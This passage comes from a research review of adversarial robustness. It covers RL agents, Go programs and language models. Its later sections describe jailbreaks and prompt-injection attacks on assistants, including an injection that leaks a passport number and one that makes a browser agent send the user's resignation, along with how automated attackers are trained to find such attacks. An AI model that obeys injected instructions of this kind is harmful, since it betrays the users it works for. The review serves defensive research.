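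| RoadRunner | 20,678 / 5,516 | 38,576 / 1,290 | 38,720 / 8,239 |

RADIAL's RoadRunner return falls by 97% when PA-AD, a learned attacker, replaces PGD. The PGD results at 3/255 and 5/255 therefore greatly overstate how well the agent resists attacks of that size. The PGD result at 1/255 is more reliable because Oikarinen and colleagues certified 99.4% of the agent's actions at that size. WocaR does best under PA-AD in all four games, but it too loses about four-fifths of its RoadRunner return.

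WocaR took 18 hours to train on these games, about as long as RADIAL. On Walker2d, its lowest return under attack was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, and it used about half the training samples and half the time. The WocaR robot lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA robot hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker.

### Reducing the largest error

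*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) introduces CAR-DQN and argues that the ordinary optimal policy is usually robust already. If so, an agent needs no separate robustness penalty, only sufficiently accurate Q-values. An ordinary DQN reduces the average squared gap between its Q-values and their training targets. The Bellman infinity-error is the largest such gap over all states and actions.

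No algorithm can check every state, so CAR-DQN approximates this maximum. For each stored step, it searches B(s) for the observation ŝ that maximizes the gap between Q(ŝ, a) and the target, using either PGD or a convex relaxation. It then gives more weight to the steps with the largest gaps.

The earlier example of narrow strips shows why this helps. If the network is wrong in only 0.1% of states, a random batch of 100 states contains none of them about nine times in ten, so ordinary training rarely corrects the error. But nearly every state has a strip within ε, so a thorough search around each sampled state would find one. PGD may still miss the strip if the gradient outside it does not point toward it, whereas a proved bound has to include it. The guarantee of robustness requires a small error everywhere, which training on samples cannot establish. It also depends on the disputed assumption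 that an attack never makes a state look like one with a different best action.

### Certificates on the return

An action certificate covers one state and one step. Even on Pong, where SA-DQN had a certificate for every action, the resulting guarantee on the return holds only for the tested starting conditions. CARRL, a method from 2020, uses interval bounds while the agent acts to choose the action whose Q-value has the highest proved lower bound. Because the Q-value is an estimate, this bound does not guarantee the actual return.

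Randomised smoothing can bound the return itself. Kumar, Levine and Feizi adapted it to agents in 2021 as policy smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to every observation before the agent acts. The proof for image classifiers does not carry over directly, because an attacker can adapt each perturbation to what has happened so far in the episode. The proof for policy smoothing handles this by showing that the worst case is no worse than a fixed attack that uses its whole perturbation budget on one coordinate of the first observation, as Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) explain in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*.

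That reduces the problem to a single shift of a bell curve, as with images. If the agent's return reaches some threshold with probability p when nobody attacks, it does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For example, if an agent earns at least 100 in 90% of episodes and ε equals σ, it still does so in at least 61% of episodes under any attack within the budget.

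Here ε limits the combined Euclidean length of all the perturbations in an episode. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.2 evenly over 1,000 steps can shift each observation by only 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.006. In RADIAL's tests, by contrast, the attacker can use the full ε at every step. The guarantee applies only to the agent with added noise, which may play worse than the original.

CROP, a framework from 2022, certifies both actions and returns against attackers whose changes are limited separately at each step. For actions, it averages the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation and derives a certified radius from the gap between the two highest averages. It certifies returns in two ways. One adds noise throughout many episodes and computes a statistical lower bound on the return. The other averages the Q-values in the same way at each step and searches the action sequences that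 the certificates leave possible, which gives tighter bounds but can require following very many branches.

These certificates concern the expected return or the chance of reaching a threshold. Li, Panda and Xiang instead bound a risk-averse measure of the return X,

(1/β) · ln(expected value of e^(βX)), with β below 0.

For small β, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises agents whose returns vary. With β = −0.2, an agent that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability scores 2.8, while one that always earns 5 scores 5.

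An attack changes the probabilities of the possible episodes. Li, Panda and Xiang enclose all the distributions an attack could produce in a larger, convex set and find the lowest score there, much as Wong and Kolter enclose a network's possible outputs. The dual problem has only two variables, and the expected value in it is estimated from sampled episodes. A safety margin for sampling error makes the bound hold with 99% confidence. The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The policy-smoothing result gives some reason to think this is the worst case, but the proof does not cover later perturbations.

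They also looked for training methods that would raise the certified score. Risk-averse training usually did, especially for large perturbation budgets, and even when they certified the ordinary expected return. In Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing game, the bounds improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8. The pattern was similar in CartPole and in a simple maintenance problem.

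In the maintenance problem, a machine's wear is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2 if the wear is below level 9, and 5 otherwise. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, so a badly worn machine is further above it, and a false reading is less likely to delay the repair. If the threshold is too low, the agent spends too much on early repairs, which lowers its return with or without an attack.

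## Training against learned opponents: Go programs and language models

Most of the methods so far assume that an attacker can change each observation by at most ε. But an opponent in a board game can make any legal move, and someone writing an email that an AI assistant will read can write anything. Because these attacks aren't limited to small changes, researchers often train a second network to find them, just as they train networks to alter an agent's observations.

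### Adversarial policies

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on simulated robots that play two-player games. The attacker controls the opponent's body and can influence what the victim sees only by moving. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO against a fixed victim, rewarding wins and penalising losses and draws. They did not need access to the victim's weights.

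The victims had trained against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps, while the attackers trained for 20 million. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversarial one did so in 86%. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result.

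When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, although it did worse against the ordinary blocker. The attack therefore works through the runner's observations, as an adversarial image does, even though those observations are accurate.

Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against a mixture of both opponents largely solved that problem. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, but they did so by tripping the runner up instead of confusing it. Gleave and colleagues found this hopeful because the defence seemed to have removed one kind of weakness, and further rounds might remove others.

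### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Visits measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by luring it into ending the game too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

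A second attacker, trained against the patched program, exploited a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

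The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before KataGo loses the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded with a mild form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games against itself started from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring. The defence did increase the computation the attacker needed to gain each point of win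 rate.

### Three defences in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, argue that Go should be an easy place to achieve robustness. The programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and nothing forces a trade-off between playing well and playing robustly. They tested three defences:

- **More of KataGo's own adversarial training.** By December 2023, the program had trained on attack positions for more than twice as long as the network that Wang and colleagues had tested.
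- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved victim.
- **A different network design.** A vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might misjudge a large ring.

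The table gives attackers' win rates, with the victim's visits in brackets where they are known.

| Victim | Attacker from before the defence | Attacker trained against this victim |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | under 5% (256) | 81% (512) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

For the nine-round victim, the middle column refers to the attacker from the preceding round. The vision transformer had never trained against any attacker, so the 2.5% figure shows only that the original attack carries over weakly to a new design. The 78% figure rules out convolution as the cause of the weakness, leaving self-play training or deep learning in general as possible causes.

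Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits with an entirely new tactic, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

The nine rounds provided some protection. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But that attacker was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the victim. The last attacker from the nine rounds trained for longer and won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

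Every attacker in those rounds captured a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people barely notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. The victim learned to beat each version without learning the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. But collecting attacks takes much more computation than defending against them. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the victims.

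### When the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the refusal. If x is a harmful request and ŷ is a harmful answer, the inner maximisation becomes

maximise log p(ŷ | x̂) over all texts x̂ that the attacker could write,

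where p(ŷ | x̂) is the probability that the model gives to ŷ after reading x̂. As *MixAT* (2025) explains, x̂ may be a rephrased version of x or may add text to it. Gradient steps don't apply directly, because no small step leads from one word to another. The number of possible texts is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add just twenty. Searching among them for every training example takes too much computation.

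Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid this search by attacking the embeddings instead of the words. With e(x) for the embeddings of x, the problem becomes

maximise log p(ŷ | e(x) + δ) over all δ of size at most ε.

Searching for perturbed embeddings has the same form as the problem PGD solves for images, and with gradients it takes orders of magnitude less compute than a search over words. One part of the training loss makes the model resist the perturbed embeddings, and the other, an ordinary fine-tuning loss, keeps the model useful. Xhonneux and Günnemann report that the robustness can carry over to attacks made of real text.

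It isn't obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against text attacks. Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no text, and an attacker who adds a paragraph goes far outside the ball of perturbations used in training. The loss found this way can therefore be higher or lower than the worst-case loss over real texts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified, linear transformer, it proves a bound on the harm from text attacks that shrinks as the radius used in embedding training grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result, that training on added text of one length can protect against added text of quadratically greater length. *MixAT* includes some real text attacks in training and takes about as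 long as training on embeddings alone.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes other methods that perturb the model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds δ to the output of a hidden layer. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the aim is to protect against failures the trainer has no examples of, such as new attacks or harmful behaviour that someone planted during training. Many different texts may produce similar activations, so one perturbation could represent many attacks. It could also create activations that no text produces, in which case the model would be trained against an impossible attack.

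### Retraining assistants against prompt injection

Assistants built on language models now read emails and web pages and act on them. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in such material to make the assistant follow it instead of the user's instructions. Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used three automated search methods to generate thousands of successful injections. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these, paired with responses in which the model ignores the injection and finishes the user's task.

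They first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections designed for its predecessor, Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Then they ran the search methods again, this time against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rates of attacks that try to make the assistant leak a passport number, first for Gemini 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

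| Search method | Email tool | Calendar tool |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% / 53.6% | 100% / 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% / 40.8% | 96.8% / 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% / 4.2% | 98.6% / 0% |

The average drop was 47 percentage points, but TAP remained almost as successful as before on the calendar tool, even though the training data contained attacks derived from TAP. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new searches.

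On the calendar tool, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success more than the fine-tuning did, to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits this simple test unusually well, and it could also block sharing that the user wants. They saw no noticeable loss of general ability from the fine-tuning, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers lose clean accuracy.

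*SecPO* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks now also succeed more than 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model designed to resist injections. *SecPO* combines a new training method with adversarial training to produce a much more secure model. This model also resists injections hidden in images, although the training did not target them.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

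OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent, which clicks and types on web pages for a user. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before submitting it. In one test, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it and releases the updated version. The company gives no attack success rates from before or after this training, and says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

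In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and defenders together at OpenAI. The attacker earns a reward when a prompt injection works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and completing the original task. The attacker may alter only one tool response or a few unprotected files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker. Training the final attacker, GPT-Red, took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

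OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also reserved whole data sets and all agentic coding tasks for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In scenarios from a 2025 public contest, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, and none of the contest's human-written attacks worked. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of the project, says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

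These are the best results so far against attacks that a model has not trained on, but the tests were less demanding than those in Go. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it could revise its text while attacking GPT-5.6 but had not trained against that model. In Go, further training against the new victim raised the attacker's win rate from zero to 47%.

Smaller studies use similar two-player training. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the attacker and defender in turn, and gives the defender equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests so that it stays useful. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies two-player training to agents that use tools. Its defender earns rewards for both safety and usefulness, and its attacker receives the negative of the defender's average reward. Because this attacker writes the whole task, it could score well by making the task impossible, much like the attacks on a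 narrow bridge that Schott and colleagues wanted to limit. GPT-Red reduces this risk by restricting what its attacker may edit.

### Coverage of the attack space

For image perturbations within an ε-ball, one good attack can substitute for most others, so networks trained with PGD have held up fairly well against later attacks. Go and language models have no known attack of this kind. Models trained in these settings learn to resist the attacks used in training, but then lose to variants. Training against a stronger attacker helps little if that attacker keeps exploiting the same weakness.

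Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few attacks, because repeating a successful one is the easiest way to earn reward. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker trained against a fixed model settled on a few themes, whatever request it started from. When one model learned to be both attacker and defender, its attacks remained varied. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports a similar benefit from regularly retraining the victim on the attacks found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. Wallace and colleagues found that even self-play often produced a narrow range of attacks when there was only one defender. With several defenders, the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses.

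*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a more direct test of the effect of variety. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two attack tools against the same small language model on 560 tasks, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. The last column gives the highest success rate among three new attacks on 40 tasks that had proved easy to attack.

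| Attack tool | Tasks broken | Successful attacks | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The difference is only 19 tasks against 11, so chance may account for some of it, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute the pattern at least partly to repetition among the attacks. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so an attacker can earn the reward by rephrasing one idea. By the researchers' measure, new attacks added little variety to either collection after the early part of training.

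An alternative, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for succeeding with a technique it has not used before. It also trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, existing attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and one retrained model completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%. Attackers that kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

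## Why the supervised recipe works less well for agents

PGD training made image classifiers much more robust but reduced their clean accuracy somewhat. Agents trained on attacked observations have often lost far more of their natural return, and learned attackers still beat many of them. One possible reason is that the worst-case objective is harder to optimise for agents. Another is that their training data change with the policy. The training attacks may also be too narrow. Experiments have tested some of these explanations much better than others.

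### Worst-case training that stalls

In a 2025 study of policy optimisation, Li and colleagues trained four simulated robots with ordinary PPO and with a worst-case version, in which the agent learns against the strongest attacker the algorithm can find. They also tested SA-PPO and their own method, BARPO. Each table cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under six attacks, two of which use attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

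| Task and ε | Ordinary PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

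Worst-case training raised the return under attack on every task but cut the return without attacks by 32% (Hopper) to 72% (HalfCheetah). In theory, this tradeoff is unnecessary as long as an attack cannot change which action is best. But Li and colleagues prove only that gradient-based training approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the policy helps. They argue that the strongest attacker creates many stationary points with low returns.

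A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a single number p, from 0 to 1, describes the policy, and the natural return is 20 + 80p. Ordinary training climbs to p = 1, with a return of 100, from any starting point. Now suppose the strongest attack does no harm at p = 0 or p = 1 but lowers the return by 200p(1 − p) in between. The return under attack is 20 at p = 0, falls to 2 at p = 0.3 and rises to 100 at p = 1. The best policy is still p = 1, but worst-case training that starts below 0.3 ends at p = 0. If the attack did half as much damage, only training that starts below 0.1 would end there.

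Li and colleagues plotted the returns of all policies in a toy task with two states and two actions. Training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a robust policy with a low return. They also prove that, in some tasks, only one policy connects two groups of robust policies. In those tasks, training that stays among robust policies can hardly move from one group to the other.

Nobody can plot the returns of every policy for a simulated robot, but the table shows indirectly that worst-case training missed better policies. SA-PPO has a higher return under the strongest attack on three of the four tasks, which couldn't happen if worst-case training had maximized that return, as it is meant to. SA-PPO's natural returns are far higher too. Adding the ordinary PPO objective to worst-case training raised the natural return on HalfCheetah from 1,412 to 4,997 and left the attacked return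 about the same.

BARPO's attacker maximises the change in the agent's action probabilities instead of minimising its return. SA-PPO penalises the same kind of change, but a BARPO agent acts on the altered observations and learns from the rewards that follow. The full method also includes the ordinary PPO objective. Even without it, BARPO's natural return on HalfCheetah was 156% higher than that of worst-case training, and its lowest attacked return was 209% higher. The full method recovers nearly all of ordinary PPO's natural return on HalfCheetah and Ant and exceeds it on the other two tasks. The strongest attack still lowers its agents' return by between 34% (HalfCheetah) and 64% (Hopper).

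BARPO's attacker should be the weaker one, because changing an agent's action doesn't always reduce its reward. Yet agents trained against it do better against strong attackers. Similarly, in certified training, the loosest bound often produces the best network. In both cases, the objective that describes the worst case more accurately is harder to optimise.

These results are good evidence that optimisation is part of the problem, but weaker evidence for Li and colleagues' explanation, because a poorly trained attacker or noisy estimates of the return could also stall training on the robots. Classifier training can stall too, but on MNIST, using larger networks fixed this for PGD training and raising ε gradually fixed it for IBP.

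### Data that change with the policy

A classifier trains on the same labelled images throughout, however badly it does on them. An agent collects its own data, so an attack during training also changes which states it learns about. Suppose a task has ten rooms in a row, and the agent gets through each room with probability 0.9 without an attack and 0.5 under one. It reaches the last room in 39% of ordinary episodes but only 0.2% of attacked ones, so training under attack would give it about 200 times less experience of that room.

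Too strong an attack can also deprive an agent of the rewards it needs to learn. But Schott and colleagues show that caution can be the correct solution to a worst-case problem. On a small grid with one goal and several fatal cells, they computed a worst-case plan against an adversary with a lot of control over the agent's movements. The plan avoided the path to the goal altogether. When they required the adversary to preserve part of the achievable reward, the plan reached the goal. The planner had a model of the environment and used no gradient training, so the first result shows that an objective that gives the attacker too much power can lower the natural return even without a failure to optimise.

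Delayed rewards also make it hard to work out which earlier action led to a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. A classifier's loss shows immediately how much harm a perturbation did. In a long episode, the harm may appear hundreds of steps later, mixed with the effects of other perturbations and of chance. This makes it harder for the agent to learn which actions to avoid, and for a learned attacker to find the perturbations that cause harm. That difficulty may explain why Robust Sarsa, which attacks each step separately, often beat learned attackers in tests by Andam and colleagues.

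Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is indirect. None of these experiments changes only the reward delay, or compares an agent that collects its own data under attack with one that learns from a fixed set of episodes.

### Robots that learn from fixed data

Some robot controllers learn from labelled examples instead of rewards. Their training data stay fixed, and training doesn't involve working out which actions led to a reward, but their mistakes can still add up once the robot moves. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a person-following robot of this kind in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. One network recognises hand signals that switch the robot on and off, and another uses laser scans of the surroundings to select one of seven movements.

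The first network was trained on images altered with FGSM. With pixel changes of one brightness level out of 256, the robot misread two gestures over seven test scenarios, the same number as after ordinary training. With changes of two levels, which people cannot see, it misread 18. The training also lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered validation images from 98.4% to 71.9%.

For the movement network, they used interval bounds to prove that the robot would never drive forward when an object was closer than 20 centimetres. An attack could make the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. But the ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, while the networks trained under three increasingly strict versions of the safety rule completed five, four and none.

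The errors also followed different patterns. The gesture network's mistakes were scattered across the scenarios, while the movement networks trained under the two milder rules failed only when driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered. Lechner and colleagues call these conditional errors and prove that worst-case training tends to produce them, though much of that conclusion follows directly from the proof's assumptions. Their practical point is stronger, because average accuracy doesn't show where errors fall, and a robot that can't get through a narrow hallway is useless there even if it performs well elsewhere.

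That experiment used one robot and a small data set, so Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 networks on three tasks, using larger networks and newer methods. In the first task, networks learned from recordings of a human driver and then steered a simulated car. Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, but none of those trained against the larger perturbations could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which the training data did not include.

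Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, but some of their gesture results do not fit that conclusion. A large vision transformer, trained with perturbations of both images and weights, correctly classified 88.9% of new test images and 89.7% of validation images under attack. With ordinary training, the same design scored 85.9% and 20.8%. The best network with ordinary training, a smaller transformer, reached 94.1% on the test images but less than 1% under attack. About five points of accuracy is a fairly small loss for that much robustness, although the attack was only a repeated form of FGSM, and a stronger one might lower the 89.7%.

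The robot studies show that adversarial training can harm a controller even when its data are fixed and no reward is delayed. The changing data and delayed rewards in reinforcement learning may increase the harm.

### Changes outside the ε-ball

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Ezgi Korkmaz tested robustly trained Atari agents against simple transformations of the whole image, such as rotations and shifts. Li and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that even agents trained with the best methods of the time, including SA-DQN and RADIAL, remained vulnerable. The harmful transformations did not depend on the agent's policy, so an attacker would not need to know its weights.

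Rotating an image changes many pixels by far more than ε, so these failures are consistent with the earlier results. They show that robustness to small pixel changes doesn't always carry over to other changes that preserve the image's meaning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that rotated images are easy to notice or easy for a defence to repair. They also argue that existing defences look strong largely because attacks within the ε-ball rarely change what an image shows. In a driving simulator, a PGD attack with ε = 15/255 added visible noise but left every pedestrian in place.

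The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary episodes to generate false observations. The model bases each false image on the agent's recent observations, so that it looks like a believable next frame. The agent's Q-values guide the model towards images that lead the agent to choose actions with low expected return, and a second network steers it away from unrealistic images. One version of SHIFT stays close to the true scene. For example, it might remove a pedestrian from a crossing so that the car does not brake. The other invents a consistent sequence of events, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

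SHIFT cut agents' returns by more than half in several environments, even when the agents used the most advanced defences. Its attacker knows the true state, the agent's policy and any defence in use, and can remove the information that the right action depends on. If a driving agent's only camera doesn't show a pedestrian, the agent can't know to brake unless it remembers earlier frames or has some other reason for doubt. A classifier would fail in the same way if an attacker replaced a picture of a cat with a convincing picture of a dog. SHIFT therefore shows how few of the possible attacks fall within the ε-ball, but it does not show that training within the ball failed.

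### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, used reinforcement learning for a supervised task, image classification. Half the time the network samples a class from its own predicted probabilities, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. It receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. Each episode lasts one step, so the images do not depend on the policy and no reward is delayed.

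The table shows how a six-layer network did on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained versions used TRADES with single-step attacks at ε = 3/255.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean length 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
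| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| PGD images made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

The other rows suggest that the apparent robustness in the first row, from a network trained with reinforcement learning alone, comes from gradient masking. Images made to fool the ordinary network fool the reinforcement-trained one far more often than images made by attacking it directly. The perturbation in the first row is also very large. Its Euclidean length of 7 is 14 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and would allow a shift of about 32/255 in every pixel value. It would be very surprising if a small network still classified over half the images correctly under a good attack of that size.

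Zou and colleagues also found why PGD works less well against the reinforcement-trained network. On the ordinary network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. Its gradients were also about a sixth as long as the ordinary network's. Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial examples still exist and are only harder for PGD to find.

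Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gives a more convincing result. The gain of 11 to 13 points over adversarial training alone persists under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack and under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. However, the comparison is unfair because the reinforcement-trained networks had 2,000 epochs of training and the others only 100. The extra epochs don't obviously explain the gain, since long adversarial training usually lowers robust accuracy.

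Random action choices and noisy gradients therefore do not by themselves prevent robust training of agents, but an agent trained this way may look robust to PGD when it isn't. Some of the unexplained resistance of ordinary A3C agents to small PGD attacks might be masking of this kind, though nobody has shown that it is.

### An uneven comparison

Some agents trained for robustness lose little of their unattacked performance, and by that measure alone they do at least as well as robust classifiers. RADIAL left most Atari returns almost unchanged, and Li and colleagues found that SA-PPO lost about 5% of the natural return on HalfCheetah and less than 1% on Ant. Robust classifiers lose an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more on CIFAR-100.

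But the tasks differ in difficulty. Most robust Atari agents train with ε = 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and many game screens have the strong contrasts that made MNIST easy. Even at 3/255, a learned attacker reduces RADIAL's return on RoadRunner to nearly zero. For the simulated robots, ε limits changes to quantities such as joint angles and speeds, so it has no equivalent in pixels.

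Supervised learning and reinforcement learning also measure performance differently. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, but the zero point of a return is arbitrary. If HalfCheetah gave every agent 1,000 extra points per episode, the 72% drop in return from worst-case training would become a 60% drop, although the robots would move as before. Failures also compound over an episode, so a classifier and an agent that resist single perturbations equally well can have very different scores.

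Classifiers have also had more data and computation. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, while robust agents are usually small networks trained for hours. More computation might narrow the gap, but KataGo's repeated defeats suggest it would not be enough against an opponent who can make any legal move.

Difficult optimisation has the best experimental support of the proposed causes, because training against a weaker attacker gave agents a higher return under the strongest attacker. Good evidence also shows that robustness to the training attack often fails to carry over to other attacks, but classifiers have the same problem, so this explains little of the difference between the two fields. Shifting data and delayed rewards distinguish agents from classifiers most clearly, but their roles remain conjecture because researchers have yet to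 test either one on its own.
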